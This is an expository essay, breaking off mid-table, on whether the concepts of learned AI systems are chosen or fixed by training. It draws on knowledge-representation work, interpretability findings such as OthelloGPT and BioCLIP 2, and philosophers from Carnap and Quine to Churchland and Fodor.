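# Ontology and representation in learned AI systems: are their concepts chosen or fixed by training?

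## Ontologies in AI systems, and what it would mean to choose one

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Artificial intelligence researchers use the word more narrowly, for the kinds of thing a system can tell apart and the relations between them. For decades people wrote those categories down by hand. Present-day models learn theirs from large amounts of text, images or sound, so researchers have to infer a trained model's ontology from its internal states and behaviour.

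People can argue about their own categories. A biologist who counts whales as mammals knows that she could sort animals by habitat instead, can change her scheme, and can explain why she keeps it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far a trained model can do the same. Whales make a good test case because two sensible schemes classify them differently, with habitat grouping them with tuna and ancestry grouping them with cows.

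### Categories written by hand

In symbolic AI, the older approach, programmers state facts and rules in a formal language and a program draws conclusions from them. Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, called an ontology an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of some part of the world, made for a purpose. Specifying it means writing down the terms, explaining in plain language what each one means, and adding axioms that limit their use. Gruber says a program commits to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the definitions. A neural network could also have commitments by that test, but it comes with no written definitions to check them against.

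Gruber thought of ontologies as designed objects, and in his own worked example he chose between alternatives and gave a reason for each change. He first defined a physical quantity as a number in a particular computer format, paired with one of seven units (metre, second, kilogram and so on). He then criticised this definition because the number format was a detail of how machines store numbers, and the closed list of units excluded every other standard of measurement. In his second version, magnitudes and units became open classes, so that later authors could add vectors or new units without rewriting the existing definitions.

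Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, argued that choosing an ontology begins with choosing a representation, before anyone lists definitions. Every representation is a stand-in for the thing itself and leaves something out, so whoever picks one also decides what to notice and what to ignore. They called these decisions ontological commitments and compared them to "a strong pair of glasses". Their main illustration was a pair of programs for medical diagnosis. MYCIN's designers used rules linking symptoms to diseases, while INTERNIST's designers used prototypes, each a classic case of a disease, which the program matched against the patient. Further commitments followed, as INTERNIST's designers then arranged the diseases by organ system, and someone still had to decide which conditions count as diseases. The paper's hard cases included alcoholism and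 chronic fatigue syndrome, which were already disputed within medicine.

For whales, a rule base built on ancestry might contain these lines:

- Every whale is a mammal.
- Every mammal breathes air.
- Every mammal suckles its young.

If a rule base classes whales as mammals and states that mammals breathe air, the program will infer that a newly added species of whale breathes air. A rule base built on habitat might instead class whales as fish, along with every other finned animal that lives in water. If another line gives all fish gills, the program will infer that whales have gills, and the author must delete that line or write an exception. An agency that licenses boats and nets could still have good reason to prefer the habitat scheme. In either rule base, anyone can read the line that classifies whales, and editing that line reclassifies all of them.

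### Categories that come from training

With neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the procedure. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. The list of numbers a layer computes for a particular input is an activation. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This repeats millions or billions of times. A language model's output is a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

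This procedure shapes how the model represents whales, even though no one specifies how to classify them. Suppose the training text contains "the whale nursed her calf" and "the cow nursed her calf". Weights that give "whale" and "cow" similar activations will help with both sentences. Giving "whale" and "tuna" similar activations will help with other sentences, about nets, tides and swimming. Training produces some compromise between these similarities.

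Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out part of the mathematics. They assumed that words close together in a hierarchy of kinds appear near each other in text more often, and checked this against WordNet, a dictionary database. For a small tree of words for organisms, the association fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words, with a fitted curve of 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), a drop of about 70% per step. From an idealised version of this pattern, they proved that word2vec, a simple method for turning words into lists of numbers (vectors), must separate broad branches first and finer ones later. The measured vectors separated plants from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. The word vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model, had much the same structure. So a taxonomy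 can come out of word statistics alone. However, the proof assumes that association depends on distance in the tree, and a word like "whale" fits that assumption less well, because writers mention whales alongside fish and ships as well as other mammals.

An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and researchers often model a feature, a property of the input that the network encodes, as a direction in that space. An activation h is then approximately a sum, a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where each f is a feature's direction and each a is the feature's strength in that input. In a toy space with one direction for living in water and another for being a mammal, the whale could be at (1, 1), the tuna at (1, −1) and the cow at (−1, 1). The whale is then 2 units from both the tuna and the cow. If training stretches the mammal direction threefold, the whale stays 2 units from the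 cow but is now 6 from the tuna, so any method that groups neighbours will put it with the cow. If training stretches the water direction instead, the whale will be grouped with the tuna. In both cases the space still encodes that the whale lives in water and is a mammal, but training has changed how much each feature contributes to distance.

Networks do not always represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of features as directions to the discovery that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". The survey separates a strong claim, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some that way. The strong claim faces counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of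 the week in a circle. The weak claim has plenty of support, but each finding holds for a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data. For example, one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

Rincón Yepes (2026), in *Phylogenetic signal in marine mammal and bird vocalizations*, ran recordings of 32 marine mammal species through CLAP, a general-purpose audio model, and grouped the species by the similarity of their activations. The species split first by the pitch of their calls. The bearded seal and the harp seal were grouped with the low-frequency baleen whales, away from the other seals. (Low-frequency recordings in the collection share a narrow bandwidth, so the equipment may explain some of this.) Within the 26 species of whales and dolphins, distance in CLAP's space correlated strongly with evolutionary distance (0.82). The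 same activations therefore support grouping by pitch and by ancestry, and which grouping a researcher sees depends on the comparison.

The ontology a system learns also depends on the structures its learning method allows. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2016) describes programs that learned a structure for 33 animals from 102 features such as "has lungs". These programs were not neural networks. A method restricted to trees produced something close to evolutionary branching. A method free to draw extra links placed the aquatic mammals near both the other mammals and the group containing the fish and the penguin. Choosing which structures to allow is the earliest layer of commitment in Davis and colleagues' scheme, and people still make that choice when the categories come from data.

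The training task is a poor guide to the categories a model will learn. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model only predicts tokens just because it was trained to. OthelloGPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, supports their warning. It was given no information about the rules or the existence of a board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined its activations with linear probes, which are simple weighted sums fitted to predict some property. Probes for black and white discs, the categories a person would probably have started with, reached about 75% accuracy. Probes for "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99%. When the researchers added the "mine" direction to the activations to flip a disc,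 the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The network's later computations evidently use the distinction between "mine" and "yours".

After its initial training, a model can change in two ways. Fine-tuning trains it further on new examples, which alters its weights; developers use this to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In-context learning uses information in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, if a user writes that whales count as fish in a fishery's records, a capable language model will usually classify them that way for the rest of the conversation. The instruction does not carry over to a new conversation.

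### Chosen, revisable, accountable

The question of whether a model's concepts are "chosen or fixed by training" combines several questions. Someone chooses a category if they adopt it while aware of alternatives and have reasons for preferring it. A category is revisable if it can change, either through the model's own operation during use or through further training by people. Whoever holds a category is accountable for it if they can understand a demand for reasons, answer it and act on it, including by dropping the category if the reasons turn out to be bad.

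People can revise concepts they never chose. Hardly anyone chose the concept of a fish, since people pick it up as small children, but a child who learns that whales breathe air can withdraw the claim that whales are fish and explain why. So the fact that a model didn't choose its categories doesn't by itself settle whether it can revise them or justify how it uses them.

An image model for biology supplies two more combinations. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, further trained an existing general model on 214 million pictures of organisms, labelled by ancestry from kingdom down to species. They chose those labels in a full sense. Working with taxonomists, they built software to reconcile conflicting names and cut some 1.36 million label hierarchies to about 952,000. The developers can explain why they sorted by ancestry, but BioCLIP 2 can't, because it only turns pictures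 and labels into lists of numbers.

The same training also had an effect that nobody chose. In the original model's activations, freshwater fish overlapped heavily with other fish. As the training set grew from 1 million images to 214 million, the two groups separated, although none of the labels included habitat. Part of the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate gaps, but the retrained model also scored higher than the original on a separate test of fish habitats (39.8% against 27.9%). Gu and colleagues' explanation is that related species tend to live in similar ways, so labels for ancestry also carry some information about ecology.

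Flipping a disc from "yours" to "mine" in OthelloGPT changes how the network represents one square, but not the distinction between mine and yours. This steers the model using an existing category, which is a weaker intervention than revising the category. Replacing mine and yours with black and white would probably take new training.

The same caution applies to accountability. MYCIN's explanation system could show a doctor the rule it had used, and Barez and colleagues point out that modern language models cannot do anything comparable. But MYCIN could not judge whether the rule was good, so a doctor who objected to it had to take that up with the people who wrote it. A language model asked why whales are mammals will give excellent reasons, but it is hard to tell whether those reasons are connected to the internal states it uses to classify whales.

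### Where opinion divides

Among philosophers, Rudolf Carnap held that people choose a framework, a system of concepts with rules for using them, on practical grounds. Paul Churchland, who drew heavily on neural-network research, thought that training shapes a conceptual scheme without anyone choosing it. Jerry Fodor denied that learning can create basic concepts, because a learner who tests a guess about what a word means must already have the concept that the word expresses. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom tied concepts to the practice of giving and asking for reasons, so on their view a system that only sorts things reliably has no concepts in the full sense.

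People who study the models directly have other disagreements. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks that learn similar tasks separately come to represent the world in similar ways, which would leave little to choose. Barez and colleagues consider the evidence fragile for the strong form of the hypothesis, in which the representations themselves converge. Other researchers doubt that a model has one definite ontology, because different tools, including the sparse autoencoders that break activations into lists of features, can give different inventories of the same network. Some suspect that models form concepts for which people have no words. An engineer's view, similar to Gruber's, is that the choice belongs to the developers who pick the data, the labels and the training objective, and that they should explain their reasons for it.

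## Carnap, Quine and Goodman on choosing a conceptual framework

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the fullest case for treating frameworks as chosen. His theory of meaning referred to properties, numbers and propositions. Fellow empiricists, who hold that knowledge of the world comes from experience, accused him of believing in abstract objects that nobody could observe. Carnap replied in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) that he had only adopted a way of speaking, and that this did not commit him to any belief about what is ultimately real.

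Carnap argued that to talk about a new kind of entity, people have to introduce new expressions and rules for using them, which together he called a linguistic framework. The most important steps are introducing a general term for the kind and introducing variables that range over things of that kind. A general term such as "number" allows sentences like "five is a number", and the variables allow sentences like "there is an n such that n is prime". Using number words is not enough to introduce the framework, since someone can say "I have ten fingers" without having the general term or the variables.

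### Questions inside and outside a framework

Carnap distinguished two kinds of question about what exists. An internal question uses a framework's own expressions, and the framework's rules determine what counts as an answer. An external question asks whether the framework's whole system of entities is real. Carnap thought that external questions, taken at face value, had no true or false answer. He thought a person asking one could sensibly mean only whether to use the framework, which is a practical question.

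Carnap's first example was the "thing language", the everyday way of talking about observable objects and events in space and time. Whether King Arthur lived and whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk are both internal questions, which people answer by looking for evidence. Calling Arthur real means placing him at a time and place that fit with everything else in the system. Philosophers have also argued for centuries, without result, about whether the world of things is real at all. Carnap thought they had failed because "real", in the scientific sense, means belonging to the system, so nobody can meaningfully apply the word to the system itself.

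That leaves a decision about language. People could keep the thing language, describe only their sensations, build a language with some other structure, or stop speaking. Carnap admitted that "there is usually no deliberate choice", because everyone picks up the thing language early in life. He still called using it a matter of decision, since people are free to give it up. This is a much weaker sense of "chosen" than considering alternatives and having a reason to prefer one.

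People can still find reasons for using a framework after they have adopted it. Carnap listed efficiency, fruitfulness and simplicity, all of which come in degrees. The thing language works very well for everyday purposes. Carnap took this as a good reason to use it, but denied that it was evidence for the reality of the thing world.

The framework of numbers works in the same way, except that people answer its internal questions by proof. For example, they can prove that there is a prime number greater than a hundred by showing that 101 is prime. Within the framework, it is trivially true that numbers exist, because this follows from "five is a number", which the rules guarantee. Philosophers who argue at length about whether numbers exist must therefore mean something else by the question. Carnap imagined a realist who says that numbers exist and that this gives him the right to use number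 language, and a nominalist who denies both. Carnap could think of no evidence that both would accept as relevant. Until they named some, he would treat their dispute as a pseudo-question.

Facts can influence a choice of framework without settling it, as they do when physicists choose coordinates for space. Every measurement gives a rational number, a ratio of whole numbers, so physicists could use only rational coordinates and never contradict an observation. But they would lose ordinary geometry, because the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not rational. They use the real numbers because that is simpler. Experience has more influence on the number of dimensions, and common observation strongly suggests three. But Carnap wrote that it might seem advisable to use four if someone proved beyond reasonable doubt that a ball had left a sealed box at a séance.

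Carnap had defended this freedom since 1932 under the name of the principle of tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology* quotes his best-known statement of it, from a book on logic: "In logic, there are no morals." Under this principle, anyone may build a logic, provided they state its rules clearly. Carnap built two, which he called Language I and Language II. In Language I, a proof that something exists always provides a way to construct an example, which suited mathematicians who distrusted other existence proofs. Language II could express classical mathematics and physics. He thought each was useful for some purposes and neither was the one correct language.

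In 1950 Carnap asked philosophers to be "tolerant in permitting linguistic forms", and he expected scientific work to eliminate the useless ones eventually.

### Whether the choice can be rational

Carnap's frameworks contain rules of inference as well as vocabulary. Steinberger (2014) argues in *How tolerant can you be?* that if standards of good reasoning come with a framework, it is hard to see which standards could apply to someone still deciding between frameworks. Some interpreters accept that the decision lies outside reason, but Steinberger disagrees because people can choose badly. A physicist who adopted Carnap's Language I would not have made a false statement, but the resulting theory would be weaker and more complicated than necessary. A colleague with the same aims could fairly object that the choice served those aims poorly.

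Steinberger's solution is a second framework, a "selection framework", with rules for comparing other frameworks. This seems to turn an external question into an internal one, so he splits the decision in two. Which goal to pursue remains a practical matter. Which framework best serves that goal is a factual question, and a selection framework can answer it. In his sketch, a framework L gets a score on each of several criteria, and the chooser adds the scores up according to their importance:

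v(L) = w₁μ₁(L) + w₂μ₂(L) + …

Each μ is a score between 0 and 1, and each w is a weight. In an example with invented numbers for the two schemes for classifying whales, the ancestry scheme scores 0.9 for predicting anatomy and 0.3 for ease of use on a dock, while the habitat scheme scores 0.2 and 0.9. A licensing agency that gives anatomy a weight of 0.2 and ease of use 0.8 gets totals of 0.42 for ancestry and 0.76 for habitat. An anatomist with the opposite weights gets 0.78 and 0.34. They can agree on every score and still have good reason to choose differently. Steinberger's full version also averages over the ways the world might be, weighted by their probability. A language of stable objects, for example, would be less useful if everything were in constant flux, as on the surface of the sun.

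But somebody has to choose the selection framework too, apparently with the help of a third framework, and so on without end. Declaring standard decision theory the only correct way to choose could stop the regress, but Steinberger points out that it has rivals, including rules that guard against the worst outcome and theories of probability built on other logics. He prefers what he calls soft foundationalism, in which people start with the standards they already have and revise them when they see an improvement, so they never have to make all the choices at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar reading by the philosopher Howard Stein, in which values guide the choice of framework, new knowledge changes the values, and both remain open to revision.

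Steinberger concedes that someone could start with standards so poor that no revision would rescue them, and that Carnap never explained how scientists came to have workable ones. He thinks Carnap didn't need to explain this, because Carnap began from a science that was already successful. This is a fair defence of Carnap, but it helps less with a trained AI model, because much of what people want to know about the model is where its standards came from.

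Eklund, in *Carnap, Language Pluralism, and Rationality*, argues that the problem never arises, because Carnap's frameworks are simply languages. The word "chips" means different things in American and British English, but facts about potatoes don't depend on either language. If people began to use "leg" for tails as well, the sentence "dogs have five legs" would become true without any dog gaining a leg. Eklund argues that norms are likewise independent of the language used to express them, so a person choosing a language can use whatever good reasons there are.

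Carnap's text supports this reading well. He calls frameworks "linguistic", names one the "thing language", and never says that a truth holds only relative to a framework. Eklund accepts that the reading has a drawback. If adopting a framework only means adopting a language, it entitles people to say "numbers exist" in that language, with whatever meaning the words have there, but does less to defend the claim that numbers exist. Eklund also allows that Carnap's separate view that value judgements are neither true nor false might bring back some form of Steinberger's puzzle.

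Eklund thinks a different puzzle is real. Suppose there are objective facts about what is rational, and also facts about a rival notion, which he calls "schmational". Sometimes the rational action is not the schmational one. A person who asks which notion she ought to follow is already using "ought", and someone with the rival concepts could ask what she "schmought" to do and get the opposite answer. One could resist the argument by doubting that such rival notions exist, but this is hard for a follower of Carnap, because Carnap was tolerant about which languages are possible.

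Philosophers also disagree about what sort of language a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, argued that frameworks are formal languages, each with its own grammar, theory of meaning and rules for weighing evidence, and that Eklund had wrongly taken them to be natural languages like English. Eklund (2023), in *Carnapian Frameworks Revisited*, replied that he had never said so, and that the distinction made no difference to his argument.

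Eklund's own example was a dispute about whether the tomato is a fruit. The two sides may disagree about what is true in English as spoken, or about whether a slightly different English would be more useful. If they agree on both points and still want to know whether the tomato is *really* a fruit, Eklund thinks they are confused. People could argue about whether whales are fish in the same three ways.

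Carnap constantly writes of constructing frameworks and laying down their rules, which favours Broughton's account of what he meant. On that account, few people have ever adopted a framework, since hardly anyone speaks a formal language. The closest thing in AI would be a written ontology of Gruber's kind. Anyone looking for a framework in a trained network would first have to reconstruct one from the network's behaviour, much as Carnap tried to reconstruct the language of science.

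### Quine's objection

W. V. Quine agreed with Carnap that people judge frameworks by their usefulness, but denied that this made frameworks different from anything else people believe. Carnap's view depends on a distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic statements, which are true because of how the world is. Adopting a framework settles the analytic statements, while the synthetic ones have to be investigated. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that nobody had managed to draw this distinction.

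Quine began with "No unmarried man is married", a truth of logic that stays true whatever words replace "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic only if "bachelor" is replaced with its synonym "unmarried man". An account of analytic truth therefore needs an account of synonymy. Dictionaries don't provide one, because lexicographers only report synonyms that people already use.

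Another idea is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a true sentence into a false one. Quine's counterexample was "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". These differ in meaning but may apply to the same animals, and if they do, swapping them in a simple language would never make a true sentence false. In a language containing the word "necessarily", the swap could do so, since it isn't necessary that every creature with a heart has a kidney. But this works only if "necessarily" means something like "analytically", which was the notion that needed explaining.

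Carnap could answer that in an artificial language, the author writes down the rules of meaning. Quine replied that such a list shows which sentences the author picked but doesn't explain what it means for a sentence to be on it. As far as he could see, only the heading "Semantical Rules" at the top of the page set these rules apart from other true statements.

Quine replaced the distinction with a picture of knowledge as a single connected fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with what people believe, they can restore consistency in many ways. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and finds none will normally give up the belief, but she could also keep it and decide that she was hallucinating. People can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs, and equally "no statement is immune to revision". Quine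 mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, the logical principle that either a statement or its negation is true. He saw no difference in principle between that and Kepler's astronomy replacing Ptolemy's. People revise logic less readily than beliefs about houses because changing it disturbs many more of their other beliefs.

Someone who used to count whales as fish and no longer does may have learned something about whales, or she may have changed what she means by "fish". If she had been working with explicit rules, Carnap could check them to tell which had happened, but Quine thought the question need not have an answer.

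Quine (1951) directly challenged the distinction between internal and external questions in a companion paper, *On Carnap's views on ontology*. In a language that reserves certain letters as variables for numbers, "are there numbers?" is about an entire category. In a language that uses the same variables for everything, it is about one class among many, like "are there black swans?" Mathematicians move between the two notations for convenience, so Quine thought nothing important could depend on the difference. He noted that Carnap could rely instead on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. But if that distinction also fails, questions about what kinds of thing exist are on a par with questions in natural science.

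People still make choices in Quine's picture, and he stressed how much freedom they have over which statements to revise. They just don't choose a framework first and form beliefs inside it afterwards. (Quine later argued that the evidence leaves open even what a speaker's words refer to, and Donald Davidson attacked the very idea of a conceptual scheme.)

Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, held that Quine's criticisms left Carnap's central points untouched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several recent philosophers have tried to keep the distinction between internal and external questions without relying on analytic truth. Eklund's reading suggests one way to do this, since people can have practical reasons to speak one language rather than another even if no sentence in either is true by meaning alone. This preserves the idea that people can choose a language,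 but it provides no sharp test of whether someone has changed languages or only changed their mind.

Neural networks fit Quine's picture better than Carnap's, because nothing in their training separates a change of meaning from a change of belief. Someone writing a rule base can at least keep definitions in one file and facts in another. Training a language model adjusts a single set of weights to reduce a single loss, whether the text defines the word "mammal" or reports where whales spend the winter.

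### Goodman's emeralds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that vocabulary affects what people should expect to happen next, whereas Carnap's tolerance might suggest that any clearly defined vocabulary will do until it proves inconvenient. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* presents the problem with a sample of 1,000 emeralds, all green. It seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green, on the principle that a generalisation gains support from its instances.

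Goodman then defined a new word. An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Each of the 1,000 emeralds is green and has been observed, so each is also grue. By the same principle, the sample supports the conclusion that all emeralds are grue. The two conclusions agree about every emerald in the sample and disagree about the next one:

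| Generalisation | Emeralds 1 to 1,000 | Emerald 1,001, not yet observed |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | green | green |
| All emeralds are grue | green | blue |

Logic alone doesn't favour "green" and "blue" over "grue" and "bleen". "Grue" may seem artificial because its definition refers to time, but Goodman argued that this depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen" to apply to things that are either blue and already observed or green and not yet observed. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition refers to time.

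Goodman looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in how people had used the words. David Hume had argued that repeated experience forms a habit of expecting more of the same. In the lectures that became *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983), Goodman praised this account of prediction as "refreshingly non-cosmic". But Hume had not explained why some regularities form habits and others don't. Goodman's explanation was that some words are better entrenched than others. People have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is the one to rely on. New words can still be used in predictions, because they can inherit some entrenchment from related words. Goodman thought "green" was the right category because it had become entrenched, not the other way round.

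This is hard to accept, because a community that had always said "grue" would be equally right, by Goodman's standard, to expect blue emeralds. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a 1965 paper that went online in 2022, argued that entrenchment does not solve the riddle. Other critics say that the symmetry between the two vocabularies holds only in contrived examples and that elsewhere facts about the world favour one description, which would mean that our preference for "green" rests on more than custom.

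These objections to Goodman's solution do not remove his problem. A finite sample always fits many generalisations, so anyone who learns from a sample must already favour some categories over others. Goodman wrote about people, but the programs that learned a structure for 33 animals were also biased towards some structures, because their designers decided which ones to allow. In Goodman's account, people favour certain categories because of a history of use that no individual chose.

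### How much control people have over their concepts

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Carnap's programme as conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts. He wanted to replace vague concepts with more exact ones and judge the replacements by how well they worked. Conceptual engineering has since become its own field, and Herman Cappelen, one of its leading figures, doubts that people have much control over the outcome.

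Cappelen's argument in *Fixing Language* (2018) starts from externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history, how experts use it and the nature of whatever people first applied it to. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a well-known example. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo took it for the name of the island, other Europeans followed him, and eventually the word came to mean the island. Nobody had decided to change the meaning, and Marco Polo thought he was using the name correctly.

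If meanings depend on factors like these, a speaker can't change a meaning just by deciding to. The factors are numerous and poorly understood, and nobody controls them. Cappelen adds that it would help less than it seems to if meanings were in the head, since people don't have much control over what happens there either. He still thinks people should try to improve their concepts, much as they hold views about how to end poverty without being able to end it.

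Steffen Koch, in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering* (2021), replied that Cappelen was looking for the wrong kind of control. No individual can change a meaning at will, but a community can do it over time by changing how its members use a word, and the main externalist theories allow for this. For example, in 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and textbooks adopted it. The members debated the merits of rival definitions, so they chose the category in a full sense, but the change depended on other people being willing to follow the institution.

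Others have aimed at something easier to change than the public meaning of a word. Mark Pinder proposed that conceptual engineers work on speaker-meaning, which is what a person intends to convey by a word on a particular occasion. People control that at least much of the time. Max Deutsch had already objected that stipulating a private meaning is hardly an achievement because it is so easy, and that philosophers have no idea how to change the public one. Jennifer Nado proposed improving the procedures people use to classify things, whatever happens to the meanings of their words. Her proposal carries over most directly to AI, because researchers can test how a network sorts whales without first deciding what, if anything, "fish" means in the network.

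Koch's reply seems the strongest of these, and it is compatible with some concepts being chosen. But those concepts are mostly technical, like "planet" after 2006 or the physical quantities in Gruber's ontology, and committees, professions and authors writing for a specific purpose usually choose them. If models fail the standard because they never chose their categories, people also fail it for most of the concepts they use every day.

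## Churchland, Fodor and Shea on how learning fixes concepts

Steinberger's chooser starts from standards she already has, and Carnap never explained where such standards come from. Paul Churchland answered that training gives a learner its first categories before it can consider alternatives. In *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?*, he objected to many philosophers' view of learning as accepting or rejecting statements, because it presupposes the concepts in those statements and so can't explain where concepts come from. The same objection applies to choosing concepts. A biologist deciding whether to sort whales by ancestry or habitat already has both concepts. If she chose those too, she needed earlier concepts to do it. She must therefore have acquired her first concepts in some other way, which Churchland thought was the gradual adjustment of connections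 between neurons.

### Concepts as regions of a space

Churchland (2007), in *Neurosemantics*, described concepts as points, regions or trajectories in the space of a network's possible activations, a theory philosophers call state-space semantics. After training, inputs of the same kind produce nearby points in this space, so the concept of a dog would be the region containing the points for dogs, with typical dogs near the centre and doubtful cases near the edge.

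One of Churchland's favourite examples was a face-recognition network built by the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell. Isaac (2014) explains in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera* that the network learned to reproduce pictures of faces after compressing them in a small middle layer. This layer put male and female faces in separate regions and grouped pictures of the same person together, although nobody gave the network the categories "male" and "female" for this task. When researchers covered a fifth of a photograph of a woman, the network still identified her, and its middle layer filled in the hidden part of her face fairly accurately. Churchland took this as evidence that the network had acquired general knowledge about faces.

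Churchland explained meaning by comparison with road maps. A map of Los Angeles is accurate to the extent that the distances between its lines and junctions match those between the roads, even if someone made it by spilling spaghetti on a sheet of paper. A single point on the map means nothing by itself, and a concept likewise gets its meaning from its distances to all the other concepts in the space. This makes Churchland a holist about meaning. For him, a conceptual framework is the whole arrangement of distances, and two individuals share a framework if their arrangements match. He thought that people earn their frameworks through years of cognitive effort, but this effort doesn't involve comparing frameworks and choosing the best.

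Churchland also argued that few concepts could be innate. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and the genome has about 10⁹ letters, so even at one letter per connection the genome is too short by a factor of 100,000. A critical review of his later book *Plato's Camera* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replied that no nativist thinks genes specify individual connections. Nativists claim only that some features of the mind develop without learning. In one supporting experiment, monkeys raised by people in gauze masks could tell faces apart almost normally despite never having seen a face.

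The arithmetic matters less for artificial networks, whose weights usually start as random numbers. But their designers fix the number of units, the pattern of connections and the learning rule in advance, and a nativist could fairly count these as built in.

### Slow learning, fast learning and culture

In *Plato's Camera*, Churchland (2012) distinguished three levels of learning. First-level learning, "Slow and Structural", creates a conceptual framework by adjusting the brain's connections. Second-level learning, "Fast and Dynamical", applies concepts the learner already has to a new subject. Newton did this when he saw that the force that pulls apples to the ground might also keep the Moon in its orbit. On Churchland's account, people can do this without first slowly building a new framework because signals that loop back through the brain change how it responds to an input. Third-level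 learning is cultural. People use language, written records and shared standards of evidence to pass on knowledge and check each other's reasoning.

Training a neural network closely resembles Churchland's slow learning, and in-context learning resembles his fast learning. For example, a language model told to count whales as fish in a fishery's records applies its existing categories in a new way within seconds.

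The comparison is weaker on how long the change lasts, because Newton kept his idea and built a theory on it, while the language model loses the fishery's convention when the conversation ends. A prompt can also supply plain facts, such as where a colleague lives, and learning those is nothing like Newton's insight. A similar objection, about people and animals, appeared in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone walking the dog meets a colleague, who points out her house, and he remembers it afterwards. A bee needs to watch another bee's dance only once to learn where the nectar is. Churchland gave no account of such cases, which involve neither a slow change of framework nor an analogy between two subjects. In-context learning seems to include both this kind of fact-gathering and the reuse of old concepts. Experiments are needed to determine whether a prompt can also rearrange the framework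 itself.

Culture also affects learning at a different stage in language models. Churchland's networks learned mostly from images, sounds and colours, and he thought language represented the world poorly. A language model starts with text, which already contains categories that generations of speakers and scientists worked out, so its slow learning absorbs the products of third-level learning from the beginning. Matthew Brown, a former doctoral student of Churchland's, accepts in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that a language model's knowledge is second-hand. He still thinks the theory applies, because language models also consist of layers of units joined by weights and perform some of the functions Churchland assigned to looping connections.

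Brown is probably right about that, but it complicates the claim that nobody chose a model's concepts. People debated and voted on some of them, such as "planet" in 2006, though the model had no part in the vote.

### When two networks have the same concept

If a concept's meaning depends on its place in a whole space, it is hard to say when two learners have the same concept. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this objection to Churchland in 1992. He could compare concepts by position only within a single space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same. So he had to explain what makes two dimensions the same in meaning before he could explain it for concepts. For example, two networks may have different numbers of units, and unit 2 in one need not correspond to unit 2 in the other.

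Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing two networks by the distances between their activations, ignoring the individual dimensions. A researcher gives both networks the same m inputs and records the activations in a hidden (middle) layer of each. Within each network, she measures the distance between every pair of activations, which gives a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The correlation between the two lists measures the networks' similarity. Rotating, shifting, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either space doesn't change the correlation, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

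In the toy whale space, if one network stretches the mammal direction threefold, the whale is 6 units from the tuna and 2 from the cow, and the tuna is about 6.3 from the cow. If another network stretches the water direction threefold instead, these distances are 2, 6 and about 6.3. The correlation between the two lists is about −0.38, so by this measure the networks are very different, even though both encode the same facts about the whale.

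Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs came from an instrument that measured each sample's light at different wavelengths. The researchers encoded these readings in several ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. One encoding used decimals between 0 and 1, another used binary digits, and another spread each reading over five units in a bell-shaped bump. The last encoding replaced the readings with the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, which still carried some information about colour because the list was in order of colour.

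In the first experiment all the networks had three hidden units, and five networks with different random starting weights learned from each encoding. The second experiment used only decimal readings and list numbers, and varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

| Networks compared | Correlation between their distances |
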